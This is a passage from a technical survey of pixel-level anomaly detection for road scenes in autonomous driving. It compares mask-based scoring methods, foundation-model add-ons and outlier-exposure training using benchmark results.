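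JSRNet, from *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, Sipka and colleagues, 2021), reconstructs much less of the scene. Its reconstruction module is trained to rebuild only the road surface from a bottleneck, a layer that holds few numbers. The layer is too small to encode an arbitrary object, so the module should reconstruct obstacles poorly. JSRNet combines the reconstruction error with the segmentation network's output to score each pixel. However, the module may also reconstruct a road surface poorly if it was missing from the training data.

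*Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches* (Vojíř and Matas, 2023) introduces DaCUP, a method that addresses varied road surfaces. Its bottleneck can represent several appearances of a known class such as road. DaCUP also compares each part of the image with known regions of the same image. A snowy patch of road resembles the snow around it even if the training images had no snow, whereas an armchair does not.

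Diffusion-based scoring estimates how probable each pixel is instead of comparing two images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to known data. In doing so, it learns the slope of the log density, which points from improbable values towards probable ones. Fitting this slope is called score matching. For a standard normal distribution, the slope at *z* is −*z*, so it is zero at the centre and its size grows with distance from the centre. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes DOoD, a diffusion-based detector that uses score matching to judge each pixel.

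Shoeb and colleagues give these results for the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown, in percent. They list no LostAndFound result for SynBoost.

| Method | Obstacle track AP | Obstacle track FPR95 | LostAndFound AP | LostAndFound FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis | 37.71 | 4.70 | 57.08 | 8.82 |
| SynBoost | 71.34 | 3.15 | – | – |
| JSRNet | 28.09 | 28.86 | 74.17 | 6.59 |
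| DaCUP | 81.50 | 1.13 | 81.37 | 7.36 |
| DOoD | 64.30 | 2.60 | 79.50 | 3.70 |

JSRNet beats full resynthesis on LostAndFound, where the streets look like those in Cityscapes, but does worse on the obstacle track, which includes snow and night scenes. Unfamiliar road surfaces are the likely cause. Lis and colleagues found that the road-texture autoencoder also did badly where the road differed from Cityscapes. DaCUP's AP is nearly equal on the two sets, which is consistent with its changes having solved that problem.

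SynBoost's advantage over plain resynthesis is smaller on the anomaly track, where unknown objects can appear anywhere in the image. Its AP is 56.4%, against 52.3% for plain resynthesis, but its FPR95 is much worse, at 61.9% against 25.9%.

Resynthesis leaves the segmentation network unchanged, so accuracy on the known classes cannot fall. It needs more computation, because each frame has to pass through the segmentation network, the generator and a comparison network that extracts features from both images. Memory is also a constraint. SynBoost segments at 2048 by 1024 pixels, generates the image at half that resolution and compares the two images at a quarter of it. An obstacle 20 pixels wide in the photograph is then only 5 pixels wide in the comparison.

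### How Mask2Former labels a pixel

Most of the strongest recent detectors start from Mask2Former, a segmentation network that predicts regions and classifies each one. It contains a fixed number (for example, 100) of learned vectors called queries. A backbone and a decoder compute features for every pixel, and a second decoder refines each query using those features and the other queries.

Each refined query *n* produces a mask and a set of class probabilities. The mask *M*_n(*x*) gives every pixel *x* a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the pixel belongs to the query's region. *P*_n(*k*) is the probability that the region belongs to class *k*, and the classes include "void" for queries that detect no region. During training, Mask2Former pairs each true region with one query and penalises errors in that query's mask and class.

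To label pixels, Mask2Former adds up the evidence from all *N* queries. The score for class *k* at pixel *x* is

*L*_k(*x*) = Σ_n *P*_n(*k*) *M*_n(*x*)

Suppose a network has one query each for road, car and person, and each query assigns a probability of 0.99 to its own class and 0.01 to void. On a patch of road, the three mask values are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.01, so the class scores are (0.95, 0.02, 0.01). On an armchair that none of the masks covers, the mask values are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, so the class scores are (0.05, 0.04, 0.03).

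An ordinary per-pixel softmax trained on three classes has to divide 100% of the probability among them, even at a pixel on an unknown object such as an armchair. Mask2Former's class scores can all be low at that pixel because no mask has to cover it.

### The RbA score

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, use this property to define an unknown pixel as one that is "rejected by all" known classes. They treat the class scores as separate yes-or-no classifiers and convert each score into a value between 0 and 1 with the tanh function. If a pixel can belong to only one class, the probability that it belongs to none is

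*p*(unknown) = 1 − Σ_k tanh(*L*_k)

Dropping the constant 1 does not change the ranking and leaves the RbA score:

*s* = −Σ_k tanh(*L*_k)

The road pixel's three tanh values are 0.74, 0.02 and 0.01, which give it a score of −0.77. The armchair pixel scores higher, at −0.12, so it is more suspect.

RbA also lowers false alarms at the outlines of ordinary objects. Suppose a pixel on the border between road and car has the class scores (0.48, 0.47, 0.01). Its maximum-logit score is −0.48, which makes it look more novel than the road pixel at −0.95. RbA combines the two moderate scores and gives −0.89, so the border looks at least as familiar as plain road. RbA reduces false alarms in ambiguous background regions for the same reason, since several queries respond weakly there.

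The formula gives only an approximate probability because masks can overlap. For example, class scores of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) would give a negative value, −0.61. RbA works as a ranking, but the engineer still has to choose a threshold from data.

Nayal and colleagues tested whether queries behave like separate classifiers. For each class, they kept only the query that specialises in it and measured how well that query segmented the class. Results hardly changed for most classes but fell for those that are rare in the training data, such as train, truck and bus, so the assumption is weaker for these classes.

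Without proxy outliers, RbA reaches an AP of 87.85% on the obstacle track, well above DaCUP and close to the 88.90% of PixOOD's version for road and sidewalk. Most of RbA's performance seems to come from its network, Mask2Former. On Road Anomaly, Yan and Elger report an AP of 24.44% for the maximum logit in its usual per-pixel form, while Nayal and colleagues report 77.31% when they compute it from Mask2Former. Switching from the maximum logit to RbA on Mask2Former raises AP only to 78.45%, though it also cuts FPR95 from 16.90% to 11.83%.

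The backbone matters as much as the mask design. Nayal and colleagues normally use Swin-B, a transformer, for RbA. When they replaced it with ResNet-101, an older convolutional network, and changed nothing else, AP on Road Anomaly fell from 78.5% to 38.1% and FPR95 rose from 11.8% to 82.7%. RbA is therefore unlikely to reach its published scores when added to a small mask network.

### Maskomaly, Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO

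Maskomaly uses an existing Mask2Former without further training. According to Yan and Elger, it combines two maps. The rejection map starts at 1 everywhere. For each query whose top class is not void and has a probability above about 0.7, Maskomaly lowers the map to 1 − *M*_n(*x*) max_k *P*_n(*k*) wherever that is smaller than the current value. The acceptance map starts at 0 and rises wherever any of four queries responds. Maskomaly's designers chose these four because they found that they tend to respond to unusual objects. The final score is 0.6 times the rejection map plus 0.4 times the acceptance map.

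On the road pixel from the earlier example, the rejection map falls to 0.05, and the score is 0.03 if none of the four special queries responds. On the armchair pixel, the rejection map stays at 0.95. If one of the four queries covers the armchair with a mask value of 0.8 and a top class probability of 0.5, the acceptance map is 0.4 and the score is 0.73.

The four queries are numbers 31, 32, 49 and 83 in one trained copy of Mask2Former. Queries acquire their roles during training, so a team that retrains the network would have to find suitable ones again, which requires some images of unusual objects.

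Mask2Former's queries attend mainly to the pixels inside their current masks, but Mask2Anomaly lets them use the background as well as the foreground. It also trains the network with proxy outliers and adds a loss that separates the masks of known and unknown objects. Its score is one minus the largest class score. This gives 0.05 for the road pixel, 0.95 for the armchair and 0.52 for the border between road and car, whereas RbA would treat the border as familiar.

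EAM measures uncertainty for each mask instead of each pixel, and trains with proxy outliers, which are objects pasted into the training images. UNO learns an additional class from the proxy outliers and combines its uncertainty about the known classes with the probability that a region belongs to the additional class. An unknown object such as an armchair can therefore score high because it fits no known class, because it resembles the proxy outliers, or both.

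The next table compares these methods on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. The figures are percentages from Nayal and colleagues, Shoeb and colleagues, and *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026).

| Method | Proxy outliers | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | No | 87.85 | 3.33 | 86.1 | 15.9 |
| RbA | Yes | 91.8 | 0.5 | 90.9 | 11.6 |
| Maskomaly | No | – | – | 93.35 | 6.87 |
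| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 93.22 | 0.20 | 88.70 | 14.60 |
| EAM | Yes | 92.87 | 0.52 | – | – |
| UNO | Yes | 93.19 | 0.16 | 96.33 | 1.98 |

Shoeb and colleagues list a higher obstacle-track AP, 95.12%, for RbA with proxy outliers. Methods trained with proxy outliers have similar AP on that track, but they differ more when scored on whole objects. UNO's mean F1, which balances missed objects against false detections, is 77.65%, compared with 68.15% for Mask2Anomaly.

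Maskomaly outperforms RbA on the anomaly track, even when RbA uses proxy outliers. But Maskomaly is much weaker on small objects. Yan and Elger measured an AP of only 17.20% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, which show small items on Cityscapes-like streets.

### Adding Segment Anything and Grounding DINO

A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data and reused for other tasks. Two examples are Segment Anything, which outlines the object marked by a point or box, and Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that match a text description. Both were trained on far more kinds of object than a driving dataset contains. They have no information about which objects a particular driving network was trained on, so engineers combine them with an existing OOD detector.

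*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses Grounding DINO to draw boxes around suspected unknown objects, then sets one threshold inside the boxes and another outside. With thresholds of 0.4 inside and 0.8 outside, for instance, the method would flag a pixel scoring 0.6 only inside a box. This helps complete an obstacle's outline without flagging every doubtful patch of background.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues first treated every pixel outside Grounding DINO's boxes as normal. This lowered the AP of RPL, a per-pixel detector trained on proxy outliers, from 96.91% to 77.12% on the obstacle track's validation images, because Grounding DINO missed some objects and boxed others wrongly. The team then gave Grounding DINO maps of the segmentation network's labels and uncertainty, and trained a small network to choose the two thresholds. With both changes, AP reached 97.71%.

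On the obstacle track's test images, adding OoDDINO to RbA raised AP from 91.8% to 94.5%, cut FPR95 from 0.5% to 0.05% and raised mean F1 from 60.9% to 89.9%. On the anomaly track, FPR95 improved from 11.6% to 7.7%, but AP fell from 90.9% to 85.6%. Boxes around ordinary objects could explain the drop in AP, since OoDDINO treats everything inside a box more sensitively.

*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents SOTA, a system that merges RbA's scores with Segment Anything's image features to fill in incomplete outlines. SOTA also multiplies the scores by a map of the road region to remove alarms away from the road, such as those on roadside trees and distant buildings. Because a tall obstacle can extend beyond the road region in the image, the system uses the unmasked scores as well.

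An unmodified Segment Anything adds almost nothing to RbA. When Zheng and colleagues prompted it with RbA's score map, AP on Road Anomaly rose only from 85.42% to 85.90%. With the same prompt and a fine-tuned output stage, AP reached 92.31%, close to the full system's 92.46%. The fine-tuning used street images with unknown objects pasted in, so much of the gain depends on that extra training.

Several of these papers report SegmentMeIfYouCan results on the validation images, which number only 10 for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track. The test sets have 100 and 327 images, and results on them can be much worse. For example, RPL's obstacle-track AP is 96.91% on the validation images and 85.9% on the test images.

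### Checking regions against text with CLIP

CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, measures how well an image matches a phrase. In *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road*, Gao, He and colleagues (2025) noticed that Mask2Anomaly gave high OOD scores to trees and sky. They used CLIP's representations of the known class names as a second classifier and added its output to Mask2Anomaly's logits. Scores on trees fell, and AP on Road Anomaly rose from 79.74% to 82.65%, but FPR95 stayed at 13.35%. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan validation images, the results were identical to those of the maximum logit on the same network.

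Yan and Elger (July 2026) use CLIP to check gaps in the road. One Mask2Former query consistently marks the road surface. Their method fills in the outline of that query's mask to find holes, where something interrupts the road. It cuts out the image patch at each hole and uses CLIP to compare it with phrases for the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP's confidence in one of them exceeds 0.8, the patch gets an OOD score of 0.05. Otherwise it gets 0.99, which replaces Maskomaly's score for that patch.

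The method requires no training and greatly improves on Maskomaly for small objects. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, it raised AP from 17.20% to 67.41% and reduced FPR95 from 35.72% to 11.20%. Adding general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road" raised AP further, to 75.01%. With only the 19 known phrases, CLIP has the same limitation as a closed-set network, since it can match an armchair only to a known class. The general phrases allow it to match the armchair to a description of an unknown object instead.

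Hole detection works only if the segmentation network leaves a hole in the road mask where the object is. If the network labels the whole armchair "road", the mask covers it and CLIP never receives the patch. An object at the edge of the road may make a notch in the mask's outline instead of a hole, and filling in the outline would not recover it. Maskomaly's scores still apply in both cases. On Road Anomaly, which has larger and more varied objects, the method improved AP by only about two points, and FPR95 was still 28.89%.

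### A single network for objects in the wrong place

LARAD, also from July 2026, does not add a separate foundation model. Mu and colleagues argue that most detectors react to unfamiliar textures, so they miss familiar objects in dangerous positions, such as a traffic cone in a driving lane. They train LARAD partly on images in which roadside objects have been moved onto the road, which widens the task to include familiar objects in unusual positions.

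LARAD keeps a mask-based segmentation network frozen and adds a copy of its last layer with separate queries for unknown objects. A small graph network passes information between neighbouring image patches, so a patch's score can depend on its surroundings. The new queries attend only to patches whose largest class score is below 0.9.

That cut-off can exclude the most confidently mislabelled objects. An armchair with a class score of 0.936 for road would get 0.064, so the new queries could not attend to it. The restriction also helps only modestly on average. Removing it lowered AP on Road Anomaly from 94.13% to 93.32% and raised FPR95 from 3.96% to 5.57%.

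On the anomaly track, LARAD reaches an AP of 96.59%, slightly above UNO's 96.33%, although UNO has the lower FPR95. On the obstacle track, LARAD's AP of 90.61% is below that of several older methods, but its FPR95 is only 0.07%. It does worse on the small obstacles in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where its FPR95 is 11.58%. Mu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on scene layout. LARAD also raises false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains.

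### Running time and model size

Mask-based methods compute their scores in one pass, but the networks are large. Yan and Elger use Mask2Former with Swin-L, a backbone of about 200 million parameters, and LARAD's backbone has about 300 million. A vehicle computer has to run such a network alongside its other tasks. If the vehicle already uses Mask2Former for ordinary segmentation, RbA or Maskomaly adds little computation. Otherwise, adopting either method also requires replacing the segmentation network.

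Adding a foundation model increases processing time. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.18 seconds per image for RbA on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and 0.37 seconds after adding the largest Segment Anything model. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.5 metres in 0.18 seconds and 5.1 metres in 0.37 seconds. With the smallest Segment Anything model, the time was 0.27 seconds, and AP on Road Anomaly was 89.70%, compared with 92.46% for the largest.

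LARAD takes 0.07 seconds per image on an RTX 4090, a high-end desktop graphics card. In that time the car travels about one metre. The two sets of timings are only roughly comparable because the hardware differs. Mu and colleagues have not yet run LARAD on the Jetson Orin, an embedded computer closer to what a vehicle might carry.

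## Training with pasted synthetic outliers

Mask2Anomaly, EAM, UNO and one version of RbA all use outlier exposure, meaning that they train on proxy outliers. The technique also works with ordinary per-pixel networks. Starting from a trained segmentation network, an engineer typically follows three steps:

1. Choose photographs from a general dataset, usually COCO or ADE20K, and discard any that show classes on the network's list.
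2. Cut out objects along their labelled outlines and paste them into street images.
3. Train the network further, with the usual loss on street pixels and an extra loss term that raises the OOD score on pasted pixels.

Methods differ mainly in the extra loss term and in how much of the network they retrain.

### Hendrycks's loss and Maximized Entropy

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the technique for classifiers of whole images. They minimise

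*L* = *L*_known + λ *L*_outlier

where *L*_known is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the outliers (0.5 in their image experiments). For a softmax classifier with *K* classes, the outlier term is

*L*_outlier = −(1/*K*) Σ_k log *p*_k

This term is smallest, at log *K*, when every class has the same probability. If the network assigns an armchair probabilities of 93.6% for road, 4.7% for car and 1.7% for person, the term is 2.40, above the three-class minimum of 1.10. Its slope with respect to logit *k* is *p*_k − 1/*K*, which is 0.60 for road, −0.29 for car and −0.32 for person. A training step therefore lowers the road logit and raises the other two.

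The effect extends to images unlike the training outliers. After training with natural photographs as outliers, a classifier of house numbers could detect emojis and letters as unknowns. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, FPR95 fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over several test sets. Images distorted with noise did not work as training outliers, because the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new unknowns no better than before. Pasting could create a similar problem if it leaves a recognisable pattern around each object.

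*Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2020) applies the same outlier term to street scenes. Its method, Maximized Entropy, weights the two terms by 1 − λ and λ, with λ = 0.9, and uses softmax entropy as the score. It trains on complete COCO photographs instead of pasted cut-outs. Each pass through the 2,975 street images added 297 photographs drawn from 46,751 without people, cars or other Cityscapes objects. After four passes, AP on LostAndFound had risen from 46% to 76%, and FPR95 had fallen from 35% to 9%.

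Many ordinary regions still had high entropy, so Chan and colleagues added a filter called a meta classifier. It groups neighbouring pixels above the entropy threshold into regions and describes each region with 83 numbers, such as its mean entropy, size and position. Logistic regression then predicts whether the region overlaps a real unknown object. At one threshold, the filter reduced false regions on LostAndFound from 8,068 to 290, but missed objects rose from 191 to 308.

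Most of this improvement does not depend on outlier training. With the original network, the filter leaves 412 false regions and 302 missed objects at the same threshold. The filter also learns from every labelled LostAndFound region except the one it is classifying, so it may work less well on unfamiliar roads.

### PEBAL

The outlier term in Maximized Entropy controls only the differences between logits. The energy score, *E*, also depends on how large the logits are, so it needs a different loss. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, proposed PEBAL, which trains the energy directly with two penalties:

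- on street pixels, max(0, *E* + 12)²
- on pasted pixels, max(0, −6 − *E*)²

The penalties push street pixels below an energy of −12 and pasted pixels above −6. At an energy of −10, the penalty is 4 for a street pixel and 16 for a pasted one.

PEBAL also adds an extra class for unknowns, which the network can choose instead of a known class. Let *o*_y be the network's output for the correct class of a street pixel and *o*_u its output for the extra class. The loss for that choice is

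−log(*o*_y + *o*_u / *E*²)

The extra class's output is divided by 144 at an energy of −12 but only by 36 at −6, so the penalty for choosing "unknown" falls as the energy rises. Two further terms favour smooth and sparse alarms. At run time, the OOD score is the energy, smoothed across neighbouring pixels.

Tian and colleagues argue that whole COCO photographs make training unstable because nearly all their labelled pixels are outliers, and that they lack the surrounding street. Their method, PEBAL, therefore pastes cut-out objects into Cityscapes images. It retrains only the final classification block, which has 1.3 million parameters, whereas Maximized Entropy retrains 137 million. On LostAndFound, the full PEBAL method reached an AP of 78.29%, while a version that maximises entropy reached 69.02% with the same pasted objects.

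### DenseHybrid

A network that learns to recognise proxy outliers may miss an object that resembles none of them. *DenseHybrid* (2022) addresses this by combining an outlier classifier with a density estimate. Zhao and colleagues describe its three losses. The first trains the known classes, the second raises the likelihood of known pixels and lowers that of outlier pixels, and the third teaches the network to tell the two kinds of pixel apart. The score is

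*s* = log *P*(outlier | *x*) − log *p*(*x*)

Suppose an armchair looks unlike the training outliers, so the classifier gives it an outlier probability of only 0.2, but its log density is −8. Its score is ln 0.2 − (−8) ≈ 6.4. A road pixel with an outlier probability of 0.01 and a log density of −1 scores ln 0.01 − (−1) ≈ −3.6. The density doesn't have to be normalised, because a missing constant would shift every score equally.

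The network's labels are still less accurate when the detector can overwrite them. On StreetHazards, *DenseHybrid* reports an mIoU of 63.0% for the known classes alone and 45.8% when the scoring includes unknown objects and the detector's errors.

### UEM

Maximized Entropy, PEBAL and DenseHybrid all change weights that the known classes use. The Unknown Estimation Module (UEM), from *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* (2024), leaves the segmentation network untouched and trains a separate module on its features. The score is a log-likelihood ratio:

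*s* = log *p*(*x* | outlier) − log *p*(*x* | known)

Shoeb and colleagues explain that UEM learns the outlier distribution from proxy outliers and takes the known distribution from the original network.

An extension of Li, Lu and colleagues' one-dimensional example shows why the choice of proxies matters. The known data are centred on 0 and the unknown data on 2, both with variance 1. A perfect density model of the known data reaches an AUROC of 85.5%. If the proxies match the real unknowns, the log ratio is 2*x* − 2, which ranks points by *x* and reaches 92.1%, the best possible AUROC.

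If the proxies are centred on −2 instead, the ranking reverses and AUROC falls to 7.9%. With half the proxies centred on each side, the ratio ranks points by their distance from 0, and AUROC is 85.5% again. In this example, using varied proxies avoids the drop in AUROC from a bad guess but also loses the gain from a good one.

A two-class classifier can learn the likelihood ratio without modelling either distribution. If *q* is the probability it assigns to "outlier", then log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) estimates the log-likelihood ratio plus a constant that depends on the share of outliers in training. The classifier can be small. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses three layers on top of frozen DINOv2 features. Each layer processes each location separately, so the surrounding road has less influence on a small obstacle's score.

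On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, UEM reached an AP of 94.38% with a classifier and 88.30% with density models. *A Likelihood Ratio-Based Approach to Segmenting Unknown Objects* found that DINOv2 features were much better than Swin features for detecting outliers, though the two performed about equally well on known classes.

RPL also freezes the segmentation network and adds the output of a trained module to its intermediate features. Zhao and colleagues warn that the detector's output can then conflict with the label map, for example when the detector flags an obstacle where the map shows no object. The planning software needs a rule for such cases.

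### The gain and its price

Shoeb and colleagues used entropy as the score before and after training their DINOv2 network on COCO outliers. On the obstacle track, AP rose from 42.73% to 81.51%, FPR95 fell from 4.27% to 0.99%, and mean F1 rose from 15.04% to 38.92%. RbA started stronger and gained less, with AP rising from 87.85% to 95.12% and FPR95 falling from 3.33% to 0.08%.

Methods that use outlier exposure do not always outperform those that don't. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, PixOOD has an AP of 85.07% without proxy outliers, while UEM and RbA have 81.04% and 79.25% with them. However, UEM has a lower FPR95 than PixOOD, at 1.45% compared with 4.46%.

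The price is usually some accuracy on the known classes.

| Method | Measured by | Loss of known-class mIoU, in points |
|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | Tian and colleagues | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Maximized Entropy, DeepLabv3+ | Chan and colleagues | Less than 1 |
| Maximized Entropy, DualGCNNet | Chan and colleagues | About 4 |
| Maximized Entropy, DINOv2 | Shoeb and colleagues | 1.6 |
| RbA | Shoeb and colleagues | 2.5 |
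| UEM | By design | 0 |

DualGCNNet, a smaller and weaker network than DeepLabv3+, lost more known-class accuracy even though Chan and colleagues gave the outliers less weight (λ = 0.25 instead of 0.9). PEBAL lost little known-class accuracy, which is consistent with retraining only the final block.

A two-point drop in mIoU can hide a serious failure on one or two rare classes. Over 19 classes, it amounts to a total loss of 38 points, almost all of which could fall on those classes, so builders should compare results class by class. Shoeb and colleagues consider even small losses highly undesirable in many applications, because a vehicle meets known objects far more often than unknown ones.

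### Does the network learn "unknown" or "pasted"?

PEBAL reaches an AP of 92.08% on the validation images of Fishyscapes Static, whose unknown objects are also pasted into street images. On the obstacle track, where the objects are real, its AP is 4.98%, compared with 15.72% for plain softmax. The network may have learned to detect signs of pasting, such as sharp outlines or mismatched lighting.

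Tian and colleagues' other results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. They compared PEBAL with the plain energy score from the same type of network trained without outliers.

| Test set | Unknown objects | Energy AP | PEBAL AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 41.68 | 92.08 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Real | 16.05 | 58.81 |
| LostAndFound | Real, scored on the road only | 66.37 | 78.29 |
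| Road Anomaly | Real, in web photographs | 19.54 | 45.10 |

PEBAL's training also improves detection of real objects, so the network can't have learned only the signs of pasting. But the gains are larger for pasted objects. AP rose by 50 points on Fishyscapes Static, where the objects are pasted, and by 43 on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, where they are real. With a ResNet-101 backbone instead, the gains were 51 and 34 points.

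The snow and night scenes in the obstacle track probably explain much of PEBAL's failure there. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested PEBAL on street images taken in bad weather and at night, with unknown objects added by a generative model. Its AP was 20.67%, even though these objects were synthetic, like the outliers it was trained on. Mask2Anomaly also trains on pasted COCO objects but reaches 93.22% on the obstacle track, so pasting alone does not make a detector fail there.

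High scores on pasted objects can still be misleading. On the hidden Fishyscapes test sets, a network with a separate outlier-detection head beat PEBAL on the pasted objects in Static (96.76% AP against 92.38%) but did worse on real objects (31.31% against 44.17%). Shoeb and colleagues left Static out of their comparison because its construction resembles outlier exposure and could reward overfitting to synthetic objects.

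Mohan, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2023) provide evidence in *Panoptic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* that training on pasted objects can carry over to real ones. They removed every image containing a bicycle or motorcycle from the training set, then tested whether their network, PoDS, would mark real ones as unknown. They measured panoptic quality, which combines how many objects a network finds with how well it outlines them. PoDS scored 39.8% on the real bicycles and motorcycles, compared with 45.9% on pasted objects from categories absent from training. The drop is modest, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

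Developers can check for the shortcut by cutting cars and pedestrians out of other street images and pasting them in the same way as the outliers. If pasting raises the OOD scores of these known objects, the network is reacting to the pasting. Adding such examples to the training data with their correct labels should weaken the shortcut, because pasted objects would no longer always be unknown.

### Changing the outliers

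The number of outlier categories made little difference to PEBAL. Tian and colleagues retrained it on random subsets of COCO classes, averaging over six draws. Training with a single class, such as dining table, laptop or clock, gave an AP of 85.84% on Static and 53.57% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found. With 75% of the classes, AP rose to 91.85% and 57.86%. The result on Lost & Found suggests that the network learned something useful about real unknowns even from one irrelevant category. The result on Static is harder to interpret, because both the training and the test objects were pasted.

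A poor source of outliers can make detection worse. Chan and colleagues trained a network on void regions of Cityscapes, where objects have no class label. The network got better at detecting other void objects in Cityscapes, but its AP on LostAndFound fell by 29 points to 17%. Entropy also rose on many ordinary pixels. They concluded that the void regions lacked variety and were too specific to Cityscapes.

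Generative models produce more realistic outliers. Inpainting fills a chosen area of a street photograph with an object generated from a text description. This avoids the hard edges of a pasted cut-out, but the new area may not match the rest of the scene.

Gao, Li and colleagues generate the entire scene instead. They paste an unknown object's outline into the label map of a street image, then use ControlNet, an image generator, to create a new image from that map. A text prompt sets the place, time and weather. Because the generator produces both the street and the object, a detector cannot identify the unknown pixels from general traces of image generation.

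The generator sometimes leaves the outline empty or fills it with a known object, so an automatic filter removes images where this appears to have happened. During training, Gao, Li and colleagues also ignore known-class pixels with unusually large losses, because the image often does not match its labels there.

Gao, Li and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on generated scenes instead of images with pasted objects, and changed nothing else. On Road Anomaly, AP rose from 79.70% to 85.47%, but FPR95 worsened from 13.45% to 22.38%. On the obstacle track's validation images, AP rose only from 88.60% to 89.80%.

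They also compared generated scenes with inpainting, using their own training method and testing on Road Anomaly.

| Generated training images | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects inpainted into the original streets | 83.66 | 10.33 |
| The same, plus separate images of altered streets | 87.64 | 9.28 |
| Unknown objects inpainted into altered streets | 89.08 | 8.16 |
| Street and unknown object generated together | 90.17 | 7.54 |

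Adding streets with a different appearance accounts for about four of the 6.5 points gained in AP. Generating the street and object together adds only about one point over inpainting the object into an altered street. In this test, varying the streets mattered more than blending the object in seamlessly. This variety may be especially useful on Road Anomaly, because its web photographs look quite different from Cityscapes.

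### Choosing outliers and holding some back

Anyone building the training set has to remove known classes from the outlier images, including from the background. Tian and colleagues show Maximized Entropy giving high anomaly scores to trees and bushes, possibly because the COCO photographs it uses as outliers contain vegetation, a known class in Cityscapes. Pasting only the cut-out object avoids this problem.

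A pasted object should have a plausible size for its distance. Random scaling can violate this, for example by making a hair dryer as large as a van. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box half a metre high is 100 pixels tall at 10 metres and 20 pixels tall at 50 metres. To build their test data, Mohan and colleagues paired each unknown category with a known one of similar size, such as a couch with a car, and copied the known objects' sizes at each depth.

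**Placement.** Mohan and colleagues put couches near the bottom of the image and aeroplanes near the top. A detector for road obstacles needs many examples on the road at different distances. If only unknown objects appear there, the network may learn to flag anything on the road, so the training images should also show cars and pedestrians in the same positions.

**Blending.** Mohan and colleagues adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of pasted objects to match the scene. Builders should apply the same adjustments to any known objects they paste, or the network could learn to identify unknown objects by the adjustments.

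**Amount and order.** Zhao and colleagues warn that training on far more outliers than is realistic can bias a network towards false alarms. In LostAndFound, unknown objects cover only 0.7% of the scored pixels. The order of the outliers may also matter slightly. Mohan and colleagues started with objects unlike any known class, such as hair dryers, and moved on to more similar ones, such as monkeys. Adding their outliers and this training order to Maximized Entropy raised its panoptic quality on unknown objects from 31.3% to 32.7%.

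Test objects should come from categories that were not used as training outliers, because new photographs of the same categories are not enough. Chan and colleagues note that their COCO training images include cats, which share visual features with the dogs in their test data. Excluding all four-legged animals from training would make the test stricter. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects still count as OOD once a network has trained on them.

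Builders also need to test on real, unpasted unknown objects that they haven't used to choose loss weights or decide when to stop training. Tian and colleagues used the public Fishyscapes validation images to choose among saved versions of PEBAL. Its AP on Static was 92.08% for the validation images and 92.38% for the hidden test set. On Lost & Found, which contains real objects, AP fell from 58.81% to 44.17%.

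## Finding unknown objects with camera object detectors

An object detector can give an OOD score only to the boxes it outputs, whereas a segmentation network scores every pixel. Lidar object detectors have the same limit.

The detector applies its confidence cut-off first, and the OOD threshold acts only on the boxes that remain. An unknown object can therefore meet one of three fates:

- A box covers it and the OOD score is above the threshold, so the system reports an unknown object.
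- A box covers it but the score is too low, so the wrong known label stands.
- No box covers it, and the system ignores it.

OOD object detection aims to reject boxes that carry a wrong known label. Open-set detection also aims to locate unknown objects, including those a standard detector would ignore, usually by adding an "unknown" output to the detector and training it on labelled or guessed examples.

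### VOS

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, is a form of outlier exposure that needs no pictures of unknown objects. Du and colleagues create the outliers as feature vectors, in the last layer before the logits. During training, VOS repeats three steps:

1. Store the features of recent objects, up to 1,000 per known class, and compute each class's mean and a shared covariance matrix.
2. Draw 10,000 random vectors from the resulting normal distribution for each class, and keep the least probable one as a virtual outlier.
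3. Compute the energy *E* of the virtual outliers and of real objects, and train a small network φ to tell them apart.

The OOD score of a box is

*s* = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(*E*)))

The extra loss is −log *s* for a virtual outlier and −log(1 − *s*) for a known object. Du and colleagues add it to the detector's usual loss with a weight of 0.1, and only in the last third of training, because features early in training do not separate the classes well enough. A weight of 0.5 cut accuracy on the known classes, measured by average precision averaged over classes (mAP), from about 49% to 36%.

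Virtual outliers lie just outside the known classes. With 1,024 independent features of variance 1, a typical vector is about 32 units from the class mean, and the farthest of 10,000 is about 35. Training on virtual outliers teaches the network a tight boundary around each class, not the appearance of any particular unknown object.

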